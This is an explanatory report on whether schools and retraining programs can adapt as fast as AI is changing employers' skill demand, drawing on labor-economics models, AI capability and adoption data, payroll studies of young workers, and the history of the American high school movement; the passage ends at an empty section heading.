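# Can education and retraining systems adapt as fast as AI changes skill demand?

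## What it means for schools and training to keep up

When a new technology changes which skills employers pay for, schools, colleges and training programs need time to turn out workers with those skills. Keeping up with artificial intelligence (AI) means increasing the supply of skills as fast as AI changes the demand for them. Demand is how much employers want a given skill, which shows up in their hiring, job advertisements and the pay they offer. Supply depends on how quickly people can learn the skill and get into jobs that use it. If supply lags for long, workers who already have the skill earn more, others fall behind, and some people lose their jobs before they have had a realistic chance to learn anything new.

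Human capital is economists' term for the skills and knowledge that make a person productive and that schooling, training or experience can increase. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers use stand-ins such as literacy or years of school, which can disagree. *Education* (Parman, 2013) gives an example from American census records. Immigrants made little progress between 1850 and 1930 as measured by literacy, but they caught up completely with native-born whites as measured by numeracy, which historians infer from how many people round their age to a multiple of five. Years of schooling can also mislead, because the same diploma can stand for more learning in one decade than in another. High school test scores, for example, rose until the late 1960s and then fell through the 1970s. Most of the rates that anyone can measure in education are rates of issuing diplomas and certificates,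 so they are only a rough guide to how fast skills changed.

### Three ways a workforce changes its skills

A workforce changes when young people enter it with different schooling than retiring workers had, when adults retrain, and when employers retrain or reorganize their staff.

Cohort replacement, in which young workers take the place of retiring ones, spreads new skills slowly however good the schools are. Suppose careers last 40 years and the workforce stays the same size. Then one worker in 40 retires each year and a newcomer takes the place. If every newcomer from now on has the new skill, and nobody already at work ever learns it, the skill reaches a quarter of the workforce after ten years and half after 20. If schools manage to change only half of each entering class, it reaches a quarter after 20 years. In a workforce that grows 1 percent a year, newcomers are a larger share,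 and if all of them have the skill, it reaches half the workforce after about 18 years. Later retirement and weak hiring of young people slow the spread of the skill, and there are recent signs of both. According to OECD figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the share of young people with jobs was lower in 2026 than in 2024, and people aged 55 to 64 accounted for about two of every three jobs added.

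Adults could in principle move much faster, since they are already in the workforce, but how many do so seems to depend on how different the new skill is from the ones they have. Using US census records of men aged 16 to 64, *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares the spread of electricity and assembly lines in manufacturing after 1900 with the spread of computers and communications technology after 1980. It scores each occupation by how heavily its industries relied on the new technology and follows employment and pay for 40 years. After 1900, employment in the manufacturing occupations rose within two decades, and older and younger men contributed about equally. After 1980, pay in the computer-intensive occupations rose quickly, but relative employment barely moved until after 2000, and the growth then came entirely from younger workers.

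Adão and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change*, attribute the difference to skill specificity. A craftsman of 1900 could use much of what he knew in a factory, whereas programming shared few skills with most jobs of 1980. The evidence covers only two episodes, and the records leave out women. The score for the early period is also crude. It depends only on whether an industry was in manufacturing, so it could reflect wartime orders as well as technology, though the pattern held when they used the electricity intensity of industries instead. They left open which precedent fits AI. People may be able to use chatbots with the skills they already have, which would favor a quick adjustment. More advanced uses may need skills that few existing jobs teach, and then the burden would fall on the young again.

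Employers can skip much of the delay, because no accreditor has to approve an in-house course and the trainee already has a job at the end of it. But a firm has limited reason to teach a skill that workers can take to a competitor, and even less to teach people it plans to lay off. In-house training therefore does least for displaced workers, who have lost a steady job because the employer closed, moved or cut the position. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey report, estimated that roughly 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need new jobs, with a range of six to 16 million. Only about one in seven of them could move into new work with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential or certification.

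### Where the time goes

Between a change in demand and a newly trained worker in a job lie six steps, and each can take anywhere from weeks to years:

1. Noticing. Someone has to see that demand has changed, from pay, job advertisements or employers' complaints, and has to believe that the change will last.
2. Funding. A legislature, a college, an employer or the student has to commit money.
3. Building capacity. Colleges and training providers design courses, win approval for them, hire instructors and find rooms and equipment.
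4. Enrolling. People have to hear about the program, qualify for it and choose it over working.
5. Completing. Students have to finish, and many drop out.
6. Finding a job. Graduates have to persuade employers who may prefer experience.

Universities publish timetables for part of the third step. The University of Missouri–Kansas City's *Timelines to Approval by Program Type* allows 18 months for a new undergraduate major, 12 for a certificate and six for a minor. OU Online's *Timeline for New Program Development* (2024), from the University of Oklahoma, gives about 18 months from first discussion to launch for a graduate program, and 12 for a major that helps adults finish a degree. The University of Kansas's *Getting Started* estimates two to three months for a dean's review and another four to five for building the curriculum. These are a few institutions' own estimates and cover different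 parts of the process, but none suggests that a college can open a new degree program in less than six months.

The steps also tend to run one after another. The Colorado Community College System's *Program Approval* advises colleges to hire faculty near final approval. This keeps a college from paying instructors for a program that never opens, but it also means the college discovers a shortage of instructors late. At the University of Missouri–Kansas City, a new four-year major takes 18 months to approve, so its first graduates look for work after five and a half years, not counting the time needed to notice the demand and secure funding. A one-year certificate on the same timetable would take two and a half years.

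Expanding an existing program is quicker, and colleges do expand when employers want more graduates in a field. Conzelmann, Hemelt and colleagues (2023) measured this response among American colleges in *Skills, Majors, and Jobs*. Their data covered nearly all online job postings, the places where each college's alumni live, and degrees and courses in around 70 majors, according to the Upjohn Institute's summary, *Colleges respond to employers' needs, new research finds*. When demand for a field rose 1 percent, degrees and credits in it rose about 1.3 percent, and the response generally grew with the time allowed. Part of the response came through instructors off the tenure track, whom a college can hire quickly. The size of the response depended on whether students wanted the field and whether the college had room, so Conzelmann and colleagues warn that a policy aimed at only one may achieve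 little.

Delays in the later steps can compound. Instructors and training places are limited, and *Too fast to adjust* (2026) suggests that if too many displaced workers need them at once, some will leave the labor force instead of waiting.

### The race between supply and demand

Economists have a simple model of what slow adjustment does to pay. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described a race between education and technology in 1974, and Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, put it in the form that most later work uses:

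ln(pay of skilled / pay of unskilled) = (1/σ) × [demand index − ln(skilled workers / unskilled workers)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns ratios into something close to percentage differences. The demand index summarizes everything that makes employers want skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily employers can use one group in place of the other. If skilled workers become 1 percent more expensive relative to unskilled ones, employers cut the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers by σ percent. A shortage of either group pushes up its pay sharply when σ is small but barely changes it when σ is large.

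The equation follows from two assumptions set out in *The Race between Education and Technology* (Goldin and Katz, 2007). The first is that output Q depends on skilled labor S and unskilled labor U through Q = A[λS^ρ + (1 − λ)U^ρ]^(1/ρ), where A is overall productivity, λ is the weight on skilled labor, and σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The second is that competition makes each group's wage equal to what one more worker of that kind adds to output. Dividing the skilled wage by the unskilled wage gives a pay ratio of λ/(1 − λ) times (S/U)^(−1/σ), and taking logarithms gives the equation, with σ × ln(λ/(1 − λ)) as the demand index. A technology that favors skilled workers raises λ.

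Suppose the demand index grows 3 percent a year, the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers grows 2 percent, and σ is 1.6, close to the usual estimates for workers with and without college. The pay ratio then grows by (3 − 2)/1.6, or about 0.6 percent a year. That is hard to notice in any one year, but after a decade the ratio is more than 6 percent higher.

Delay matters more when demand growth jumps. Suppose demand and supply both grow 2 percent a year, then demand growth rises to 6 percent and supply takes six years to respond. Over those six years, the pay ratio rises 2.5 percent a year and ends about 16 percent higher. If supply growth then reaches 6 percent too, the gap stops widening, but supply has to grow faster than demand to close it.

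Schools alone probably could not keep up with changing skill demand. In a hypothetical workforce, 40 percent of workers are skilled, 2.5 percent are replaced each year, and retirees have the same skill mix as the workforce. If half of the newcomers are skilled, the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers grows only about 1 percent a year. If all of them are skilled, it grows about 6 percent a year at first. Faster growth would have to come from retraining adults already in the workforce.

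The model's demand index can't be observed directly, so Katz and Murphy had to infer it from pay and numbers of workers, after choosing a value for σ. The model also sorts all workers into two groups and leaves out unions and wage rules, which Goldin and Katz had to add to explain some periods. In *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) found that it needs additions to explain recent decades, when the payoff to the highest levels of schooling rose faster than the payoff to other levels. If AI does the work of graduates, the demand index for college skills may fall, and then producing more graduates would be the wrong response.

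### Seeing a shift before pay moves

Pay reflects changes in demand only after they happen, so researchers who want earlier warning use AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks current AI could do or speed up. *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, introduced the usual test, which counts a task as exposed if access to AI could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality.

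Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed*, had seven AI models apply an updated version of that test to 18,796 task-occupation pairs from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what workers do. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system passes the test alone, one half if success would need extra software, deeper integration or the ability to interpret images, and 0 if no system could pass. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by each task's share of working time. If workers spend 30 percent of their time on tasks that score 1 and 20 percent on tasks that score one half, the occupation scores 0.4.

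The weight of one half on indirect exposure is a convention, and data can't settle what it should be. The same occupation scores 0.3 with a weight of 0 and 0.5 with a weight of 1. The choice can reverse a conclusion. Mouchel and colleagues adjusted one version of their index to match actual use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That version gives a lower count of exposed workers than the 2023 scores when the weight is one half, but a higher count when the weight is 0 and only direct exposure is included.

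Another problem is that policy studies still rely on the 2023 scores, which describe what GPT-4 could do. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) cite a replication by Yin and colleagues, who had three newer models apply the same rubric and got average exposures that differed 3.6-fold. Averaging over tasks can also mislead, because if one slow step holds up everything after it, speeding up the other steps saves little. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reviews this criticism.

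Even a perfectly accurate exposure score would measure only capability (what AI can do), not adoption (how widely employers use it) or displacement (how many workers lose jobs because of it). The three can change at very different speeds. Mouchel and colleagues found measurable use of Claude at work for only 7.6 percent of the tasks they could match with usage data, though people may use other companies' products for the same tasks. An exposure score gives a college reason to look more closely at a field, but it is a poor basis for forecasting job losses.

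### Finding out whether training worked

Programs can enroll and graduate people quickly without making them more employable, so speed means little without the earnings return, which is the extra pay that the training causes. Evaluators estimate this return in two main ways, and their estimates can differ considerably.

In a matched comparison, researchers compare participants with similar people who did not take part, usually matching on age, schooling, past earnings and location. If people who completed a course earn $9,000 a quarter and their matches earn $8,000, the apparent return is $1,000 a quarter. But people who sign up for training may be more determined or have better contacts, and administrative records don't capture that. If the participants would have earned $8,700 anyway, the true return is only $300 a quarter. The comparison can also understate the return when people retrain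 because they know their old trade is finished, since their matches may not face the same threat.

A randomized trial deals with this by assigning applicants to the program or a comparison group by lottery. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, so a later difference in pay comes from the program or from chance. But some people who win a place never attend, and some who lose the draw find a similar course elsewhere. A trial therefore often measures the value of being offered this program on top of whatever else was available, which can be much less than the value of training compared with no training.

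Neither method easily shows what would happen if a program grew tenfold. Graduates of a small program may get jobs that other applicants would have taken, and *Too fast to adjust* cites 2013 research documenting such competition. Results also arrive late, because a trial that follows people for three years after a two-year course reports at least five years after the first of them enrolled. A college needs roughly that long to design a new major and graduate its first class.

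## How fast AI is changing the demand for skills

In late 2026, AI's abilities are growing much faster than employers' use of them, and there is little sign so far of widespread job losses. By one measure, the length of the software tasks the best AI models can finish is growing about tenfold a year. The share of American firms that use AI rose from 17 percent to 25 percent in just under a year. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is still growing, although employers have cut back on hiring people in their early twenties for these jobs. How fast jobs are changing matters most to a college planning a new program, but it is the hardest of these speeds to measure.

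### Capability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures what AI can do by how long the same work would take a person. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR records how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has each AI model attempt every task about eight times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent, so a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take an expert five hours.

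From 2019 through 2025, the longest AI time horizon, measured by how long a person would take to do the tasks a model can finish, doubled a little less than twice a year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave it only a one-in-five chance of passing 40. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours. In November, METR found that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). If the trend held, the horizon would become 32 times as long in the 18 months that a new major can take to win approval.

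This growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. The 12-hour estimate had a wide 95 percent confidence interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis under different assumptions about the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR also warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure, in the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

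Employers can't necessarily give AI work that takes as long as the test tasks. METR's tasks mostly have checkable answers, and Faisal reports that no model met the bar on work that depends on judgment. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from test scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the test trend implied. The ratios are rough because Naam estimated the test horizons from a broader index of scores. Even a much smaller gap would mean that tenfold a year overstates how fast AI is taking over paid work.

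### Adoption

The best long-running measure of AI use by American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses and asks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share that had used it rose from 17.3 percent in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6 percent at the end of September 2026, according to Census figures compiled in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, about 0.7 percentage points a month, half of all firms would be using AI in about three years. This is only a rough guide, because new technologies seldom spread at a steady rate.

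Firms have predicted their own use of AI fairly reliably so far. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and a staff note from the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use had reached that level by the end of June. From December 2025 to early May 2026, between 20 and 23 percent expected to use it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Actual use had passed the top of that range by October.

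Changes in the survey's wording make longer comparisons difficult. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. On that question, the share rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). It jumped to about 18 percent when the Bureau began asking about any business function, so that jump doesn't measure how fast AI spread. There may soon be another break, because since October 19, 2026, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence", the term that an executive order told federal agencies to use for AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

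The share of firms using AI also understates the share of people who work where it is used, because large firms use it more. Willison's averages of the six surveys up to early October are 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3 percent for those with one to four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32 percent when each firm was weighted by its number of employees. Workers can also use AI without their employer reporting it. In a separate survey of individuals, about 41 percent used generative AI for work in November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

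Other sources give much higher figures for firms. More than half of the businesses that use Ramp, a corporate-card company, paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. But Ramp's customers are not a cross-section of American firms. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but average use was only an hour and a half a week.

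An hour and a half is about 4 percent of a 40-hour week. A firm can count as an AI adopter long before it redesigns any job, but the skills employers pay for change when jobs are redesigned. Adão and colleagues found that computers took about two decades to shift men's employment between occupations.

### Jobs and hiring

Firms surveyed about AI report almost no effect on employment. In Census surveys between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3 percent of firms said that AI had increased their headcount over the previous six months, 2.0 percent said that AI had reduced it, and 95.7 percent reported no change. Tabarrok notes that the answers were much the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives and found that nine in ten saw no effect on employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment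 by 0.7 percent over the next three.

Payroll records can pick up changes in employment that managers may not attribute to AI, such as a vacancy they never advertised. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records through June 2026 from ADP, a payroll company. The study followed firms that appeared in the data every month from January 2021, so that ADP's gaining or losing a client would not look like a change in employment. The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. The researchers matched job titles to occupations, sorted the occupations into fifths by AI exposure using the 2023 scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and tracked employment by age from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

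The study found no economy-wide displacement. Total employment in the sample grew about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4 percent. Between November 2022 and June 2026, however, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

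On the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew four percentage points, to 19 percent, in 11 months. The August 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported the 13 percent decline that many people remember, but that estimate came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to each firm. Comparing it with 19 percent makes the change look 1.5 times as fast as it was.

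The gap came from hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. Base pay barely diverged either, although the records leave out bonuses and equity. A college that tracked only starting salaries would so far have missed the change.

The decline was also largest where people used AI to replace work. For each occupation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated requests that handed a task over to Claude from requests for help with it. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, occupations one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing tasks over had about 10 percentage points less employment growth, and the relationship weakened with age. Using Claude for help was not linked to lower employment, and among workers over 40 it went with slightly faster employment growth.

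### How much of the gap is AI

None of this proves that AI caused the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. To test several other explanations, they compared employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth, then adjusted for other differences between occupations. Each range below is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

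| Adjustment | Gap, in percentage points | Rough 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Share of jobs offering remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates seem the weakest alternative explanation. They began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Millet, 2026) suggested them as a possible cause. Adjusting for them changes almost nothing. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how each occupation responded to interest rates before 2020, which was mostly through goods-producing industries. But the gap kept widening after rates had peaked.

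Remote work has stronger support as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. David Deming, a Harvard economist, told NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT. He thinks employers are less willing to hire beginners they would have to train remotely, and an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found remote work more important than AI. Adjusting for remote work removes only a small part of the gap in the ADP data, but researchers using online profiles and job advertisements found that it removes much more. This disagreement is unresolved.

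Adjusting for education cuts the estimate in half, from 18 points to 9, and it's unclear which figure is more accurate. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, college graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation, so it is hard to separate the effect of exposure from that of schooling. If AI is good at the skills colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 points is closer to the truth. If something else hurt young graduates, such as lost learning during the pandemic, 9 points is the better estimate.

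The pandemic also complicates the starting point. Relative employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed that rise, and by November 2022 these occupations were roughly where they had been in 2018 and 2019. The other 17 points came later and are hard to explain as a return to normal.

A more serious problem is that ADP's clients may not represent the country, because they include too many large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024 the ADP gap was 13 points, but the same comparison in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, gave only 2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They disagree in education, health and public administration,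 where, in the survey, young people's employment grew faster in exposed jobs than in less exposed ones. The Census Bureau's changes to the survey's population weights explain part of the difference, but young people may also have found exposed jobs with employers outside the ADP sample.

Government employment records support the direction of the result. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, combined industries and states into groups and found that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in the fifth of groups most exposed to AI fell 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Anders Humlum, a University of Chicago economist, objects that if AI were the cause, firms that use it heavily should be hiring fewer beginners. He pointed NPR to a study of more than 21,000 firms by Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs, in which entry-level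 headcount at the firms that spent most on AI grew 12 percent in the two years after they adopted it. This is evidence against the idea that each firm simply replaces junior workers with software. But firms that buy a lot of AI may have been growing anyway, and they could be taking business from competitors that then hire less.

Employers have probably cut entry-level hiring in exposed office jobs, and AI is a likely contributor. The 19 percent figure looks like the upper end of AI's possible nationwide effect, since the gap shrinks with education and in national data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revised paper, that they don't know whether the trend will speed up, level off or reverse.

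### Graduate unemployment in summer 2026

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no clear sign that unemployment has risen among new graduates, although a rise might be expected if employers are hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, and looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had left school and whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree. They compared June through August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years, because this group's unemployment rate runs nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when a new class starts looking for work.

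Young graduates' unemployment did not jump in summer 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but had not searched in the previous four weeks, since discouraged graduates could be missing from the official rate. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Like Deming, they found some evidence of a link with remote work.

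Both studies can be right, mainly because they count different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count jobs in exposed occupations, while Fairlie and Wu count people without work. In the ADP data, about 57 of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Employment in those occupations then fell 11 percent, to about 51, while employment in the rest grew 10 percent, from 43 to about 47. Total employment at these ages therefore fell by only about 2 percent. A graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst but became a store supervisor would add to the shortfall in exposed jobs without adding to unemployment.

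The two studies also follow different people. The payroll data include young workers without degrees, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that few graduates enter. If AI is hurting young people with and without degrees, comparing the two groups will hide some of the harm. The payroll sample also leaves out firms that opened after 2021, while the household survey counts graduates working at those firms as employed.

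Fairlie and Wu's baseline may also matter. Their comparison years include summers when the payroll gap had already opened, so they could detect only further changes. The Current Population Survey is also fairly small, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it very noisy when they divided young workers by occupation, so a modest increase could go undetected. The New York Fed put unemployment at 5.7 percent for recent graduates aged 22 to 27 in June 2026, against 4.1 percent for all workers, but graduates' rate can exceed the average for many reasons besides AI.

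The payroll result is probably the more useful warning for colleges, because graduates can all have jobs and still not use what they studied. Computer science enrollment is already falling as students react. Brynjolfsson, Deming and Humlum, who disagree about AI's current effects, all signed an open letter in July 2026 warning of a transformation that could exceed the Industrial Revolution.

### Which skills are rising and falling

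Job advertisements provide weak evidence of how AI is changing the skills employers want, though they should be the most direct source. Popa, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce*, searched 157,552 English-language advertisements from 2018 to 2025 for lists of skill terms and calculated mentions per 1,000 advertisements each year. Terms such as "prompt engineering", "fine-tuning" and "model validation" rose sharply after 2021, while routine ones such as "data entry" and "manual coding" declined.

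The direction of change that Popa and colleagues report is plausible, but the speed can't be trusted because they pooled 12 public datasets with advertisements from a humanitarian jobs site, and these sources cover different years and kinds of job. Several contain only AI or data jobs, and one contains only advertisements from 2019. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 ordinary advertisements mention an AI skill, compared with 900 in every 1,000 in a dataset of AI jobs. If that dataset supplies none of the advertisements in one year and a fifth of them in a later year, mentions rise from 10 to 188 per 1,000 even though no employer has changed what it asks for.

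Popa and colleagues also write that AI is shortening the life of skills, but they counted mentions of skills and did not measure how long each stayed useful. Job advertisements may also be getting less reliable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more vacancies but be less serious about filling them. Colleges that plan courses from job advertisements could respond to demand that doesn't exist.

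The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorts occupations by how people learn them. Codified knowledge, such as law or mathematics, can be written down and taught from a textbook, while tacit knowledge, such as how to handle conflicts or coach others, comes from practice. The study bases each occupation's codified score on required schooling and subject knowledge, and its tacit score on required experience and on-the-job training. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while mid-career and senior employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge.

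The codified result disappears after adjusting for education, so it may only reflect a weak market for graduates. The tacit result remains after the same adjustment. If it reflects AI, the skills gaining value are those that schools are least able to teach, because people mostly learn them at work. Young people normally learn them in entry-level jobs, and employers in exposed occupations are filling fewer of those.

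## The American high school movement, 1910–1940

The high school movement was the rapid spread of secondary schooling across the United States in the early twentieth century, and it is probably the best case on record of schools responding to a change in skill demand. About 9 percent of young Americans finished high school in 1910, and about half did by 1940. Other rich countries took decades longer. *Egalitarianism and the Returns to Education* (Goldin 1998) reports that as late as 1962, only 15 percent of British 17-year-olds were in school, while almost 70 percent of young Americans graduated. But employers' demand for educated workers had risen some 20 years before American enrollment took off, and the share of the workforce with a diploma did not reach half until the mid-1960s.

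### The pace of the expansion

Most of the evidence comes from Claudia Goldin, a Harvard economist who rebuilt enrollment and graduation counts for every state from old school reports. The table shows graduates as a percentage of all 17-year-olds, combining figures from Goldin and Katz's *Mass Secondary Schooling and the State* (2011) and *Education and Income in the Early 20th Century* (1999), and Goldin's *How America Graduated from High School* (1994).

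| Year | Whole country | Outside the South |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 6 | – |
| 1910 | 9 | 11 |
| 1920 | – | about 20 |
| 1930 | 30 | 35 |
| 1935 | – | about 50 |
| 1940 | 51 | – |

High school enrollment, as a percentage of the population aged 14 to 17, rose from 18 percent in 1910 to 24 percent in 1914 and 71 percent in 1940. Growth was fastest outside the South between 1920 and 1935, when the graduation rate rose about 30 percentage points, or two points a year. It then barely changed for 20 years. The South started much lower and rose steadily into the late 1950s, so the national figures show a slower, smoother rise than most places experienced.

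Sources differ slightly on enrollment in 1910. Doxey, Karger and Nencka (2026), in *High Schools and the Uneven Rise in American Opportunity*, count 1.06 million high school students that year, about 15 percent of the age group rather than 18. Coverage probably explains part of the difference. Goldin added students in college preparatory departments, whom earlier statistics had missed, and used the states' higher figures where states and schools reported different numbers. Doxey, Karger and Nencka (2025) report that enrollment rose from 18 to 73 percent and graduation from 9 to 50 percent, nearly the same rise as Goldin and Katz report, but for slightly older teenagers.

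The 1940 census, the first to ask Americans how much schooling they had, contains a much larger error because many older people exaggerated. Among native-born men born in 1900, 22 percent said they had finished twelve years of school, but school records suggest that only about 12 percent could have graduated. The census answers therefore make the high school movement look earlier and more gradual than it was.

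### What employers wanted and what they paid

By 1900 big companies and department stores needed far more people to keep accounts, write letters and sell. Manufacturers employed 13 production workers for every white-collar employee in 1900 and six in 1909. Clerical workers made up about 5 percent of non-farm workers in 1900 and 11 percent in 1920. The companies and stores wanted workers with good English, bookkeeping, typing, shorthand and some algebra. From the late 1910s, chemical companies and other technical firms also wanted craftsmen who had studied geometry, chemistry and mechanical drawing.

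Pay reflected the shortage. In 1890–95, men in ordinary office jobs earned 1.7 times as much as men in factory production jobs, and among women the ratio was 1.9. Office jobs usually required at least some high school and factory jobs did not, so the gap roughly indicates what high school was worth in pay.

Iowa's 1915 state census gives a more direct estimate. It recorded how many years each resident had spent in each type of school and how much they had earned the year before. The federal census did not collect similar information until 1940. Goldin and Katz compared earnings by years of schooling in a sample of almost 60,000 people, adjusting for likely work experience, race, birthplace and time in the country. Each year of high school was associated with about 11 percent higher earnings for men, and about 12 percent for men under 35. At a 12 percent return per year, a young man with four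 years of high school would earn roughly 60 percent more than one with none. Education Next's *The Human Capital Century*, adapted from a speech by Goldin, puts the 1915 return at almost double that of 1955.

The Iowa return probably reflects what high schools taught, because men outside farming gained almost nothing from staying past the ninth year in a one-room "common" school. Young men in manual work earned about 9 percent more for each year of high school, and high school also paid on farms. For young women, nearly all the gain came from moving into clerical work or teaching. Family wealth may explain part of these gains. Families who could do without a teenager's wages may have helped their children in other ways, and Goldin and Katz had no data on how much land farmers had inherited.

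### Two decades of preparation

The pay gap between clerks and factory workers was already wide by 1890–95, but high school enrollment did not start rising rapidly until about 1910. Goldin thinks demand for educated workers rose shortly before 1890, because civilian clerks at Army forts in the 1850s had a smaller pay advantage over factory workers than similar staff had by the 1900s. This evidence is weak, since nobody knows how many of the clerks were managers.

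Much of the delay came from the schools themselves. In 1890 most high schools prepared students for college, teaching a lot of Latin and few skills useful in office work. A national commission did not propose a graduation standard until 1902, and each state then had to accredit its own schools. Many rural districts had too few teenagers to fill a high school, so they had to merge with their neighbors or set up a joint school. Voters often resisted losing control of the lower grades.

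School districts built and paid for most schools in this period. There were almost 130,000 districts in 1932, most of them tiny, and only about a fifth had a high school. State and federal governments together supplied only about 16 percent of school funds in 1925. Local control let a town with enough willing taxpayers build a high school even if most voters in the state would have refused. In Britain and France, by contrast, expansion had to wait for national legislation. Teenagers whose district had no high school had to pay tuition to attend one elsewhere, until states passed "free tuition" laws that charged the home district. Nebraska did so in 1907 and Iowa in 1913. Iowa had 140 high schools in 1890 and 805 in 1914, by which time most of its incorporated towns had one.

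School construction mostly kept up with enrollment in the 1920s. In 230 cities outside the South, new schools absorbed more than 80 percent of the growth in students, and the number of students per teacher fell slightly. Between 1933 and 1937, when cities were short of money, new schools absorbed only 42 percent of the growth, and the rest crowded into existing schools. How much students learned in the crowded schools is unknown, because Goldin had no measure of quality.

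The curriculum also changed. The share of high school students taking Latin fell from half in 1900 to 16 percent in 1934, when 17 percent were learning to type. Courses in specific industrial trades did badly, partly because firms and unions would not cooperate and partly because taxpayers suspected they were subsidizing particular companies.

### Why some places moved faster

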